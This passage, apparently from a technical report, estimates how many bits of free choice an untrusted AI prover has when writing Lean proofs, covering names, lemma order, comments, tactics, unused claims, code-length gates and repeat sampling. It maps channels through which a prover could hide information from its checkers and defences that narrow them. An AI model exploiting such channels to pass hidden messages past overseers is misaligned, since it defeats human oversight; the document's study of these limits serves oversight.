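The prover in that example chose a short citation, and Mathlib's contributors chose the thousands of items it depends on. If the library is fixed and the prover did not write it, only the citation counts toward the prover's free choice. If the prover also wrote the library, the choices it made there count too.

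Nikolaou suggests treating a lemma and its proof as interchangeable, which would merge the finer versions with the originals. This would require simplifying through the whole library, which nobody yet has a feasible way to do at Mathlib's scale. Coarser measures can't replace this approach, because in both of his studies every measure that equated Euclid's proof with its finer version also equated Euclid's proof with Goldbach's or Furstenberg's.

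## Names and the order of lemmas

Some of a prover's choices, such as renaming a lemma, moving it further up the file or adding a comment, don't change the steps of any proof.

Suppose a proof contains k items that the prover can name freely, and each has m acceptable names. There are mᵏ ways to name them all, so the names contribute k log₂ m bits.

In the proof of a ≤ c + 1 that has an intermediate claim, k is 1 because the prover chooses only the name `hac`. The trusted person who wrote the statement fixed `a`, `b`, `c`, `hab` and `hbc`, and the library fixed the two lemma names. The value of m depends on who checks the name. Lean accepts almost any word, and there are about 217 billion strings of one to eight lower-case letters, which gives 37.7 bits. If a reviewer allowed only `h`, `h1`, `hac` or `this`, the choice would fall to 2 bits. The one-line script names nothing, so naming adds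 0 bits there.

The formula assumes that the prover picks each name independently. But two lemmas in a library can't share a full name, so if the prover names ten lemmas from one pool of 16 names, there are 16 × 15 × … × 7 possibilities, or 34.8 bits instead of the formula's 40. The formula overestimates here, which is the safe direction to err.

AI-written proofs contain many intermediate claims to name. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compares four AI-written Lean libraries with Mathlib and two other human-reviewed libraries. The AI-written libraries have between 0.81 and 3.22 intermediate claims per theorem, while Mathlib has 0.21. If each claim had 16 acceptable names, the choice of names would provide 3.2 to 12.9 bits per theorem in the AI-written libraries and 0.8 bits in Mathlib. Authorship may not explain the whole difference, because Mathlib's own archive of one-off proofs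 has 0.89 claims per theorem.

Lemmas need names too. In the AI-written libraries, 14 to 37% of declarations are private, compared with 1.1% in Mathlib. Among them, Meta's Atlas library has about 31,000 private declarations, whose names would give about 126,000 bits at 4 bits each. No other file can use a private declaration, so software can easily standardize its name by changing only one file.

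### Numbering variables by position

Logicians can write a proof term without naming its bound variables. A bound variable is one that the term itself introduces, as `fun hac =>` introduces `hac`. In 1972 Nicolaas de Bruijn proposed replacing each use of a bound variable with a number, now called a de Bruijn index, that counts the other variables introduced between the variable's introduction and that use. In `fun x => fun y => x`, the final `x` becomes 1 because `y` comes in between. The term `fun p => fun q => p` becomes the same expression, so the choice of names disappears.

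The term for a ≤ c + 1 becomes

```text
(fun => Nat.le_succ_of_le 0) (Nat.le_trans 1 0)
```

The first 0 stands for `hac`. In the right half, 1 stands for `hab` and 0 for `hbc`, which the theorem introduces in that order.

Lean's kernel works with these numbers, so renaming `hac` does not affect the check. But Lean also keeps the original name next to each `fun` for display, so a reader who receives the full proof term can still see it. The choice disappears only if software deletes those names or replaces them according to a fixed rule, as Nikolaou did before comparing the structure of his proofs.

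Published lemmas still need names. Other files refer to `Nat.le_trans` by name, and no enclosing `fun` introduces it, so there is no position to count from. Lean's developers chose that name, but the prover chooses the names of any lemmas it publishes. Software could number those lemmas from the top of the file, but it would have to update every file that cites them, and the numbers would depend on the order of the lemmas, which the prover also chooses.

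### How far convention narrows the choice

Libraries restrict the names of published lemmas by convention. In Mathlib, a theorem's name describes its conclusion, and authors build it from standard pieces. For example, Aryal splits `Nat.le_succ_of_le` into `Nat`, `le`, `succ`, `of` and `le`. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) applies the same convention to an AI agent that tidies Lean proofs. The agent's instructions require names that describe the conclusion and forbid creative or abbreviated ones.

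If a convention left only one acceptable name, a program that had learned the convention could predict the name from the statement. In *Deep Generation of Coq Lemma Names Using Elaborated Terms*, Nie, Palmskog and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to do this for Coq, another proof assistant, on four projects from a family with strict naming conventions. The names have about four pieces on average, from a vocabulary of 2,328. If any four pieces were allowed, a name would contain 44.7 bits of choice. The best network included the author's exact name among its top five suggestions for 18% of lemmas. For those lemmas, log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits are enough to pick the name from the list. The other 82% are harder to interpret, because the convention may allow many names or the network may not have learned it. The networks were small by today's standards, but their task was easier than usual because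 the researchers left out the quarter of lemmas with the most deeply nested statements.

An expert's opinion is better evidence about m. Nie and colleagues also ran their best network on a library outside the family, where it reproduced 36 of the 690 names exactly. The library's maintainer commented on 150 of the other suggestions and found about 20% of them good. Roughly 30 lemmas therefore had at least two acceptable names, or at least 1 bit of choice each. He approved of `supp_kfilter` as a replacement for `supp_kfilt`, because the abbreviation made readers work harder, but rejected `eq_kfilter` for another lemma as too generic. So the convention rules out many names but does not always determine a single one.

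A naming convention reduces free choice only if someone enforces it. The kernel accepts `supp_kfilter`, `eq_kfilter` and `lemma_17` alike, and an untrusted prover can ignore instructions to follow the convention. Software can check that a name is made of standard pieces, but checking that those pieces describe the lemma's conclusion takes more judgement. This matters because names account for 76% of the extra bits per token that Aryal measured in OpenAI's text relative to Mathlib's.

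### Arranging the lemmas

In a Lean file, a lemma must come before any proof that uses it, but the prover can otherwise arrange the lemmas in any order. These dependencies form a graph with an arrow from each lemma to every result that uses it. An allowed order is called a linear extension, or topological ordering, of the graph. The number of bits contributed by the order of the lemmas is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of linear extensions.

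*Approximate Counting of Linear Extensions in Practice* (Talvitie and Koivisto, 2024) gives an example with six items, a to f. If we treat the items as lemmas, c uses a; d uses b and c; e uses c; and f uses d and e. Only 7 of the 720 possible orders respect these dependencies, so the choice of order falls from 9.5 bits to 2.8.

Ten lemmas that don't depend on one another can appear in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which gives 21.8 bits. If each lemma uses the one before it, they form a chain with one possible order and 0 bits. If the ten lemmas form two independent chains of five, choosing which five of the ten places belong to the first chain determines the whole order. There are 252 such choices, so the order gives 8.0 bits.

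If two independent groups have p and q lemmas, the number of joint orders is the number of orders of the first group, times the number of orders of the second, times the number of ways to choose which p of the p + q places the first group takes. If every lemma in one group must precede every lemma in the other, the number of joint orders is just the number of orders of one group times the number of orders of the other.

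If no lemma has more than one direct user, the number of orders for n lemmas is n! divided by the product of n counts, one for each lemma. Each count includes the lemma itself and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. For the two chains, this gives 10! / (5! × 5!) = 252 orders. The formula may suit parts of some AI-written libraries. Asher and Pellegrino found that in two of the four, at least half of the text belongs to declarations that exactly one other declaration uses.

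The graph can miss some dependencies in Lean. For example, if an author marks a lemma for automatic simplification, Lean's `simp` tactic may behave differently in all later proofs, even those that never cite the lemma. Some orders that look valid will then fail to compile or produce different proof terms, so the count is slightly too high. An author can also reorder independent intermediate claims within one proof, but this rearranges the proof term, so this choice alters the derivation.

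### Why exact counting is hard

A program can easily find one valid order by repeatedly picking any lemma whose dependencies are already in place. Counting all the valid orders, which are called linear extensions, is much harder. Brightwell and Winkler proved in 1991 that counting them exactly is #P-complete, as Chan and Pak recount in *Linear extensions of finite posets* (2023). The class #P contains problems that ask how many solutions there are, where a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. An example is counting the ways to make a logical formula true. A method is considered fast if its running time grows no faster than a power of the input size. "Complete" means that a fast method for counting linear extensions would yield a fast method for every problem in #P. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

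Counting the valid orders of lemmas can be hard even when the dependency graph is shallow. Dittmer and Pak (2020), in *Counting Linear Extensions of Restricted Posets*, proved that the problem remains #P-complete for partial orders of height two. In a file with such an order, some lemmas use others, but the lemmas they use depend on nothing else in the file.

The theorem concerns the hardest graphs of each size, and a computer can count the orders exactly for many small or simple graphs. The standard method takes each lemma that could come first, counts the orders of the remaining lemmas in the same way, and adds the results. Storing the result for each set of remaining lemmas avoids repeated work, but n lemmas can still require about 2ⁿ results. Oka (2026), with help from Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT, reduced this to about 1.791ⁿ in *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2ⁿ*, settling a question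 Koivisto posed in 2013. For 60 lemmas, the new figure is about 750 times smaller, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. According to Talvitie and Koivisto, programs that exploit the structure of the graph can in practice count the orders of up to about 60 items exactly.

For larger graphs, an estimate is enough, because an error of a factor of two changes the result by only one bit. One of Talvitie and Koivisto's methods drops some dependencies until exact counting is feasible, draws random orders that respect the remaining ones, and measures what share of these orders also respects the dropped dependencies. If the simplified graph has 2⁴⁰ orders and one sample in eight passes, the original has about 2³⁷ orders, or 37 bits. Their methods produce accurate estimates for several hundred items.

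Whole libraries are too large for these methods, but simple bounds still apply. If at most w lemmas are mutually independent, each place in the order has at most w candidates. Chan and Pak therefore bound the number of orders of n lemmas by wⁿ, so the choice of order contains at most n log₂ w bits.

Consider 1,000 lemmas in ten layers of 100. Each lemma depends only on lower layers, and each lemma above the lowest layer uses a different lemma from the layer just below. The prover can always write the layers one after another and put the lemmas within each layer in any order, so there are at least (100!)¹⁰ valid orders, or 5,248 bits. The lemmas also form 100 chains of ten, and each chain must appear in sequence, so there are at most 1000! / (10!)¹⁰⁰ valid orders, or 6,350 bits. The simpler limit, with w = 100, gives 6,644 bits. The order contributes between 5.2 and 6.4 bits per lemma, whatever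 the other dependencies between layers are.

Software can remove the choice of lemma order without counting the possible orders. At each step, it places the alphabetically first remaining lemma whose dependencies are already in place. The order then depends on the lemmas' names but adds no free choice beyond the choice of names.

### Layout and comments

Comments can contain more bits of free choice than everything else in the file. A comment of 1,000 characters, each chosen from the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, gives 6,570 bits, more than the order of the 1,000 lemmas in the example. Spaces and line breaks add more choices, which a standard formatter removes by rewriting every file with fixed spacing and line breaks. If the formatter keeps comments, another program has to delete them, as Aryal's software does before measuring a text. This should happen before compilation,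 because Lean copies documentation comments into its compiled files.

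## Tactics, intermediate claims and alternative arguments

Choosing a different tactic, adding an intermediate claim or using a different argument usually changes the derivation, so these choices remain after software standardizes names, order and layout.

### Interchangeable tactics

While Lean runs a tactic script, it keeps a list of goals, the statements that still need a proof. A tactic closes a goal by proving it completely. If a script closes k goals and the prover can close goal i in bᵢ interchangeable ways, the tactics alone allow b₁ × b₂ × … × bₖ scripts. Their contribution in bits is

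log₂ b₁ + log₂ b₂ + … + log₂ bₖ.

Ten goals with two options each and five goals with four options each give 10 + 10 = 20 bits.

Bourigault (2026), in *LEANPOLISH*, used a program that shortens Lean proofs to count how many tactics from a menu of 15 can close the same goal. Wherever a command closes a goal, one version of the program restores the proof state at that point and tries the tactics on the menu that are shorter than the original command. On average, 2.2 to 3.4 of them worked, and at least two worked in 55 to 74% of places. A choice between two options is worth 1 bit, so the menu gives an average of at least 0.55 to 0.74 bits per goal. Even if the original command counts as another option, the average is at most log₂ 3.2 to log₂ 4.4, or 1.7 to 2.1 bits. A proof that closes 100 goals would therefore have about 55 to 210 bits of choice from this menu.

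One of the goals, from a problem in the Putnam university mathematics competition, is to prove that n = (a² + a)/2 + (b² + b)/2. The original command was `simpa [add_assoc] using h₁`. The menu tactics `linarith`, `omega`, `gcongr` and `tauto` also close the goal, so there are five options, or 2.3 bits.

The menu leaves out explicit proofs and tactics with arguments. For example, `nlinarith` accepts a list of hints, and in another Putnam proof Bourigault's software removed hints that the tactic did not need. Each unneeded hint adds 1 bit, because an author can include or omit it. `tryAtEachStep`, a tool on Reservoir, can test tactics outside the menu. It runs a chosen tactic at every step of a file and reports where that tactic closes the goal.

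Some choices of tactic change the proof script but not the proof term. If `h` is the only assumption that matches the goal, `exact h` and `assumption` build the same term, so the term doesn't record which one was used.

### When one choice changes the later goals

The sum is exact only if each choice leaves the options for every other goal unchanged. Suppose a prover can begin by induction or by rewriting the goal. Induction leaves two goals with four ways to close each, so it leads to 4 × 4 = 16 scripts. Rewriting leaves one goal with eight ways to close it, so it leads to 8 scripts. The total is 24 scripts, or 4.6 bits. But adding up the logarithms along a finished script gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 bits for an induction script and 1 + 3 = 4 bits for a rewriting script.

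The correct method works over the whole tree of proof states. For each tactic that applies to a goal, it multiplies the counts for the goals that the tactic leaves, because the prover must prove them all. It then adds the results for all the tactics, because the prover needs only one of them. It takes the logarithm only at the end, once it has the total for the whole tree.

David and Zaionc (2009) use this rule in *Counting proofs in propositional logic* to count proofs exactly. They treat each goal's number of proofs as an unknown and write one equation per goal. Suppose the goal is p, and the assumptions are p and "p implies p". A proof can cite the first assumption or apply the second to any proof of p, so the equation is n = 1 + n. Only infinity satisfies it, which is correct because a proof can apply "p implies p" any number of times. Without the assumption p, the equation becomes n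 = n, which every number satisfies. David and Zaionc always take the least solution, here 0, which is correct because p no longer has a proof.

One method counts only proofs in normal form and forbids some repetitions, such as splitting into the same two cases again inside one of those cases. Without these restrictions, every formula would have either no proofs or infinitely many. *Inhabitation in Simply-Typed Lambda-Calculus through a Lambda-Calculus for Proof Search* (2016) gives a similar recursive count for goals with finitely many normal proofs, in a logic whose only connective is "implies".

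The same rule works under a length limit. To count the proofs with exactly ℓ steps, one takes each possible first step, divides the other ℓ − 1 steps among the remaining goals in every possible way, and multiplies and adds as before. The "p implies p" example has one proof for each number of applications, including zero, so a limit of 1,000 applications leaves 1,001 proofs, or about 10 bits.

For real Lean proofs, the tree is far too large to list. *Estimating the Number of Nodes and Paths in a DAG* (Rote, 2026) analyses a method that Donald Knuth devised in 1962 for estimating the size of such trees from random walks. Each walk follows one available option at random in each state, and the product of the numbers of options along the way is an estimate of the number of scripts. Walks that reach a dead end count as zero. In the example with 24 scripts, a walk that starts with induction gives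 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 and a walk that starts with rewriting gives 2 × 8 = 16. Each happens half the time, so the average is 24.

The average is correct in the long run, but a few rare walks may account for most of it. Rote tested a related version, which estimates the number of states in a graph, on a graph with 4,096 states. Ten walks averaged 199, which is 4.4 bits too low, and ten million averaged 3,104, which is 0.4 bits too low. Random tactics seldom complete a proof, so nearly all walks through a Lean proof would count as zero, and a small sample could easily miss the few that succeed.

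Bourigault's results show that choices also interact in practice. Some edits compile separately but fail together, which makes the sum of logarithms too high. Others become possible only after an earlier edit, so a sum based on the original file omits them. Partly for this reason, running LeanPolish repeatedly on its own output raised the share of text it removed from proofs in miniF2F, a set of competition problems, from 19.7% to 27.5%.

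### Intermediate claims

The first script for a ≤ c + 1 names the claim a ≤ c and uses it once, while the one-line script writes the proof of a ≤ c in place. Whether to name the claim is a binary choice of 1 bit, and naming it also requires choosing a name.

The prover can choose whether to name each part of a proof term that is itself a proof. A term with k such parts has at least 2ᵏ versions, which gives at least k bits of free choice, even if its author named none of the parts.

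If a proof uses a claim u times, the writer can either cite the claim or repeat its proof each time. That gives 2ᵘ versions, or u bits, although every repetition makes the proof longer.

A valid proof can include claims it never uses, such as 0 = 0, so it can contain unlimited bits of free choice unless its length is capped. Aryal processed about 254,000 proofs in Mathlib. If an unused line can cite any one of these results, it adds log₂ 254,000, or about 18 bits, and ten such lines add about 180 bits.

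Provers leave a lot of unused material in their proofs, probably without any purpose. Of the 33,286 distinct edits that Bourigault collected, 51.6% delete something unused, ineffective or unreachable. One proof contained more than 20 commands after the goal had been closed.

### Claims in Mathlib and in OpenAI's library

Aryal examined how much work intermediate claims do. He measured the size of each proof term by its number of nodes, first as written and then with every claim removed. He also calculated the size of a version that keeps only the claims that save space. If a proof uses a claim u times and the claim's own proof has s nodes, his rule keeps the claim when

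(u − 1) × s > u + 1.

The left side is the size of the copies that the claim avoids, and the right side is the space needed to name it. If a claim is used once, the left side is 0, so the claim never saves space. A claim used twice saves space if its proof has at least four nodes.

Aryal applied this to proofs of at least ten steps, taken from Mathlib, OpenAI's library and two human research projects, one on Carleson's theorem about Fourier series and the other on turning a sphere inside out.

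| | Mathlib | Human research code | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs measured | 143,448 | 3,195 | 25,928 |
| Proofs with an intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% |
| Claims never used | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Claims used once | 74% | 77% | 82% |
| Claims used more than once | 25% | 22% | 16% |
| Proofs made larger by their claims | 13% | 26% | 40% |

The human research code is about halfway between the other two, both in the share of proofs that contain a claim and in the share of proofs that claims make larger. Mathlib's reviewers shorten and rewrite proofs before accepting them, so much of the gap may come from comparing a polished library with research code. The comparison is rough because the human research code covers only 11 projects.

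The certificates that automation writes into proof terms could also distort the results. Automation appears in 21% of OpenAI's proofs and 4% of Mathlib's, so Aryal repeated the comparison using only proofs that don't call it. A random OpenAI project still had more claims per 100 steps than a random Mathlib project 95% of the time, compared with 94% for all proofs. The excess size due to badly chosen claims was as marked as before, but the difference in proof length shrank considerably.

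OpenAI's proofs also leave out useful claims. If a proof repeats the same reasoning in several places, stating it once as a claim can save space. On proofs without automation, OpenAI's library achieves 55% of the available saving, human research code 82% and Mathlib 86%.

These figures measure redundancy, which shows where the choice lies but not how much there is. Aryal gives the excess size in bits, but his bits are the logarithm of a ratio between two sizes, not of the number of valid proofs. OpenAI's figure of 0.071 bits per proof means that its proofs are about 5% larger than they would be with the best selection of their claims.

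The percentages also don't mean that OpenAI's prover had nearly three times as much choice as Mathlib's authors. A claim used only once marks a place where the prover took the longer of two options, but an author who wrote the step in place had the same two options. The typical OpenAI theorem has a proof term of 27 steps, and the typical Mathlib theorem has one of 18.5. If half of these steps could be either named or written in place, there would be about 13 bits of choice in the OpenAI theorem and 9 in the Mathlib theorem.

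As with naming conventions, instructions about claims can produce a uniform style without reducing the number of valid proofs. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes an AI-written version of a topology textbook in Isabelle, another proof assistant. This version has more than 16,000 intermediate steps marked with `have`, all explicitly named because the project's instructions required it.

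### Alternative arguments

An entirely different argument adds few bits. If one argument for a theorem has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ valid versions and a second has just as many, the two together have 2¹⁰⁰¹, so the second argument raises the free choice from 1,000 bits to 1,001.

The law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about which primes leave the remainder of a perfect square when divided by another prime, has unusually many proofs. Nikolaou notes that Franz Lemmermeyer's catalogue lists more than 200. If 200 arguments each have the same number of versions, the choice among them adds log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, to the figure for a single argument. If some have many more versions than others, the choice adds less to the figure for the argument with the most versions.

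Yet the choice of argument may matter more to a reader than hundreds of bits spent on names and unused claims. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, point out that correct proofs differ in how much insight they offer and whether their ideas transfer to other problems. Their benchmark, ProofRank, contains 382 competition problems, which language models solve in ordinary mathematical prose. To measure how varied a model's proofs are, they take four of its solutions to a problem, discard any incorrect ones, and have another language model group the rest by technique. They then calculate the entropy of the groups, which is at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

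Petrov and colleagues also ask models to solve a problem by a specified technique. This test is more relevant than the entropy for estimating free choice, because it can reveal arguments that a model is able to use but might not use unless told to.

The proof language may also affect how much proofs vary between provers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had language models write proofs in a very sparse system, whose proofs apply axioms and a rule that derives q from p and "p implies q". Different models often produced the same proof, except for the order of some steps. This suggests that the models have similar habits, but longer or less obvious proofs may also be valid.

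### A full count for a ≤ c + 1

For a theorem this small, it is possible to count every script that a fixed menu of options allows. Suppose the prover may choose among the following:

- **Argument.** The script goes through a ≤ c, goes through b ≤ c + 1, or leaves the whole theorem to automation.
- **Tactic.** In the first two arguments, the intermediate step uses a library lemma, `omega` or `lia`, and the last step always uses a library lemma. The third argument uses `omega` or `lia`.
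- **Intermediate claim.** The script writes the intermediate step in place or states it as a claim, whose name is `h`, `h1`, `hac` or `this`.
- **Unused claim.** The script may also contain one unused proof of 0 = 0, with a name from the same list. Two claims in a script must have different names and can appear in either order.

| Kind of script | Without the unused claim | With the unused claim |
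|---|---|---|
| Intermediate step in place | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| Intermediate step as a claim | 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 | 24 × 3 × 2 = 144 |
| Automation only | 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Total | 32 | 176 |

There are 208 scripts in all, which gives 7.7 bits. Without the unused claim there are 32, or exactly 5 bits.

Simply adding the bits for each kind of choice gives too high a figure. The menu offers three arguments (1.6 bits), three tactics (1.6), a step in place or as a claim (1), four names for that claim (2), an unused claim or none (1), four names for the unused claim (2) and two orders (1). The sum is 10.2 bits, as if there were 1,152 scripts. It counts the same script several times in these places:

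- A step written in place has no name, so "in place or as a claim" and the four names allow five options together. Simple addition treats them as eight.
- The same applies to the unused claim, which has a name only if it is present.
- The two claims cannot share a name, so there are 12 pairs of names instead of 16.
- The order matters only in scripts that contain both claims.
- The argument that uses only automation has no intermediate step, and it has two tactics to choose from instead of three.

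If software deletes the unused claim and writes every intermediate step in place, eight versions remain, which is 3 bits of choice. The other 4.7 bits come from the claims, their names and their order.

The total depends heavily on which options are allowed. If the unused line may cite any of the 254,000 results in Mathlib instead of proving 0 = 0, the number of scripts in the last column rises from 176 to about 45 million, and the free choice rises from 7.7 bits to 25.4.

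## Estimates from language models and repeated sampling

Nobody can list every option for a proof of several hundred lines the way one can for a ≤ c + 1. One way to estimate the number of options is to use a language model, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. Another is to ask a prover for many proofs of the same theorem and check how often the same proof recurs.

### From probabilities to code lengths

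A language model processes a text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a symbol or a piece of a name. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability P of the whole text is the product of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that appear in the text, and the code length is log₂(1/P) bits. If a text has four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1, then P is 1/64 and the code length is 1 + 2 + 3 + 0 = 6 bits. The last token adds no bits because the model gave it probability 1. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that probabilities and code lengths are interchangeable except for rounding to whole bits.

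Aryal used code lengths to compare the source text of Mathlib and OpenAI's library. He trained a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the four before it, on Mathlib. If a piece of a name is not in the training text, the model encodes it character by character, so the total is a true code length. To avoid testing a model on its own training text, he divided Mathlib into five parts and scored each part with a model trained on the other four.

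| Source text | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Mathlib | 5.15 |
| Human research code written for later inclusion in Mathlib | 5.15 |
| Human research code | 6.67 |
| OpenAI's library | 7.00 |

Subject matter doesn't explain the gap between Mathlib and OpenAI's library. OpenAI's median project takes more bits in all 17 areas of mathematics that are well represented in both. Pieces of names account for 76% of the gap, while syntax adds only 0.28 bits per token.

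The figures measure how closely a text follows Mathlib's habits, which is why human code written for Mathlib gets the same figure as Mathlib itself. A model trained on OpenAI's library would probably give Mathlib the higher figure. The higher figure for OpenAI's library is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's prover had more valid proofs to choose from.

Aryal also trained a model on Mathlib's proof terms. He first reduced each step to its general form, leaving out the names of assumptions and most of what the step is about, and the model then predicted each step from the one above it in the tree. Steps averaged 3.27 bits in both libraries. When he kept only proofs whose intermediate claims all save space, the average was 3.37 bits for OpenAI's library and 3.13 for Mathlib. OpenAI's average had been lower before because its unnecessary claims are easy to predict.

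At 3.27 bits per step, the typical OpenAI theorem comes to about 88 bits and the typical Mathlib theorem to about 60. These totals leave out the detail that Aryal removed, but they include steps that no author chose. These steps are certificates from automated tactics, which make up 32% of the steps in OpenAI's proofs and 9% in Mathlib's.

### Subtracting what the theorem forces

A code length includes bits for everything the model failed to predict, even text that the prover could not have written in any other way. If a theorem has only one valid proof within the length limit, that proof contains 0 bits of free choice, even if a model needs 300 bits to encode it.

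Part of the correction is to condition the model on the theorem statement and count only the bits in the proof. A 5-gram model can make little use of the statement because it predicts each token from only the previous four. Aryal's figures for source text also include the bits in the theorem statements, which a trusted person may have written.

The rest of the correction is to condition on the proof being valid. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, give the formula for this, although they use it to train provers. They discard every output that Lean rejects and scale up the probabilities of the others in proportion. If Z is the share of the model's outputs that Lean accepts, the probability of each valid proof rises from P to P/Z, and its code length falls to

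log₂(1/P) − log₂(1/Z).

Suppose a theorem has eight valid proofs, and a model that has read the theorem gives each one a probability of 1/64. Encoding each proof then takes 6 bits. The checker accepts 8/64, or one in eight, of the model's outputs, so the correction is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Subtracting this from 6 leaves 3 bits, which is the free choice among eight proofs. Text that all valid proofs share adds no bits, because it has probability 1 once the invalid outputs are excluded.

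The match is exact here because the eight proofs are equally likely. When valid proofs are not equally likely, the corrected code length varies from proof to proof. Its average, weighted by the proofs' probabilities under the filtered model, is that model's Shannon entropy, which is a lower bound on the free choice.

For a hard theorem, Z may be too small to measure. If a model fails in all 1,000 attempts, Z is probably below 0.3% and the correction at least 8.4 bits, but the correction could be several hundred bits. The uncorrected code length is then too high by an unknown amount.

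A stronger model would lower the uncorrected figure because it could use the theorem, the rest of the file and the relevant parts of the library to predict much of the text that the theorem forces. Even a small change to the model would reduce the number of bits needed for names. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) describes cache models, which also learn from the text they have just processed, so a new name would take many bits only the first few times it appeared. On average, though, the code length of a prover's texts cannot fall below the prover's entropy. A model that has memorized a published proof would need almost no bits for it, even if the theorem had thousands of other proofs. Better prediction brings the code length closer to a measure of the prover's habits but does not change the number of valid proofs.

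### A limit from Kraft's inequality

Code lengths can nevertheless limit the free choice from above if the person asking for the proof enforces a maximum. The argument relies on prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where a codeword ends. If the codewords have lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂, ℓ₃ and so on, Kraft's inequality states that

2^(−ℓ₁) + 2^(−ℓ₂) + 2^(−ℓ₃) + … ≤ 1.

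*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a short proof. Each codeword corresponds to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that codeword. The codeword 01, for example, corresponds to the interval from 1/4 to 1/2, and a codeword of ℓ bits corresponds to an interval of width 2^(−ℓ). No codeword begins another, so the intervals don't overlap and their widths add up to at most 1. Unrounded code lengths satisfy the same inequality because each 2^(−ℓ) is then the probability of a text, and these probabilities add up to at most 1.

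Suppose a gate accepts a proof only if it is valid and its code length is at most L bits under a fixed public model. Every accepted proof contributes at least 2⁻ᴸ to the sum. If the gate can accept N different proofs, then N × 2⁻ᴸ ≤ 1, so N ≤ 2ᴸ and the free choice is at most L bits.

This limit holds for any prover, whatever its capabilities or goals. It also holds if the language model is poor, but the gate is then less useful because ordinary proofs have long codes. A 200-token proof takes 1,030 bits at Mathlib's average of 5.15 bits per token and 1,400 bits at OpenAI's average of 7.00. A gate with L = 1,100 would accept the first proof and reject the second until somebody rewrote it in a style closer to Mathlib's. If a stronger model needed only 2 bits per token, L could be about 400. If the gate restricted only length, the limit for an 800-character proof would be about 5,260 bits, because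 each character can take 95 values.

The gate's limit includes invalid texts with short codes, so correcting for validity can tighten it. The total probability of all valid proofs under the model is Z, so N × 2⁻ᴸ ≤ Z, and the limit falls to L − log₂(1/Z). If the model produces a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts, this subtracts 10 bits. If it produces none in 1,000 attempts, one can subtract 8.4 bits with 95% confidence. Overestimating Z is harmless here because it only loosens the limit.

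The model must be fixed before the prover delivers its proof, because a prover that could choose the model could pick one that gives a short code to the text it wants to deliver. If the gate accepts a proof that passes under any of 16 fixed models, up to 16 × 2ᴸ proofs can pass, which raises the limit by 4 bits. Training the model on the prover's earlier proofs is riskier, because the prover then influences which texts have short codes.

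### Surprise relative to a library

A high surprise score may not measure choice. *Proof Perplexity* (Das and Banerjee, 2026) reports a perplexity of 388, out of a possible 501, for a proof by Anthropic's Claude that more than two-thirds of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a particular line.

Das and Banerjee tried to measure how much of the proof is new compared with Mathlib. They gave each of the 2,399 declarations behind the Lean version two scores between 1/501 and 1. The first is high if a prover could easily rebuild the declaration's proof with at most 50 tactics, using earlier declarations and a shortlist of 500 Mathlib results. The second is high if the declaration's size and citations are typical of some area of Mathlib. The lower score is the declaration's recoverability, and the logarithm of its reciprocal is its surprise. They averaged the surprise over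 all declarations, giving larger proof terms more weight, and exponentiated the average to get the proof's perplexity. A perplexity of 1 means that every declaration is fully recoverable. A perplexity of 501 means that the proof is as surprising as a blind guess among the 500 results and one option that does nothing.

The logarithm of 388 is 8.6 bits, but this does not measure free choice, because the calculation does not count the other valid proofs. A theorem could score 501 because its only valid proof is unlike anything in Mathlib, which leaves the prover no choice, while a routine lemma with thousands of valid proofs could score close to 1. If a prover rebuilds a step with its own shorter proof, the step has at least two valid proofs, yet this success can only lower the perplexity.

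The score also depends on the shortlist and the library. With a shortlist of 1,000 results, the maximum score for the same proof would be 1,001. Von Neumann's trace inequality, which dates from 1937 and is used in Claude's proof, received the maximum surprise because Mathlib did not yet contain it, although its structure is ordinary for linear algebra. Das and Banerjee therefore interpret their result as evidence that a prover could not recover the proof from Mathlib. Of the 2,399 declarations, 1,992 have the lowest possible recoverability. This evidence is indirect, since they used the finished Lean proof to calculate the effort of rebuilding each declaration instead of running a prover.

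### Counting repeats

Repeated sampling requires only the prover's proofs, not the probabilities it assigns to them. One samples many independent proofs of the same theorem, discards the invalid ones, and counts how often two are the same. Matches are more common when the prover draws on fewer proofs.

The probability that two sampled proofs are identical is the sum of the squared probabilities of the individual proofs. *Finite-Resolution Information from Collision Statistics* (Gates, 2026) estimates it by dividing the number of matching pairs of samples by the total number of pairs. The reciprocal of this probability is the effective number of proofs, the number of equally likely proofs that would produce repeats at the same rate.

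Suppose a prover returns 100 valid proofs, of which 89 are distinct: 80 occur once, 7 occur twice and 2 occur three times. A proof that occurs twice gives one matching pair, and a proof that occurs three times gives three, so there are 7 + 6 = 13 matching pairs. The 100 samples form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, so the estimated chance of a match is 13/4,950, or 0.26%. The effective number of proofs is the reciprocal, 4,950/13, or about 381. This gives log₂ 381 = 8.6 bits, while counting only the distinct proofs gives log₂ 89 = 6.5 bits. By chance there could easily have been 9 or 17 matching pairs, which would give 9.1 or 8.2 bits, so the estimate is accurate to about half a bit.

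The Good–Turing estimate provides a check. It approximates the probability that the next proof will be new by the share of the sample made up of proofs that occur only once. Here that share is 80%, so the prover is far from running out of new proofs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound for this estimate, but it is weak for small samples. At 95% confidence, the bound is 52 percentage points with 100 samples and 5 points with 10,000.

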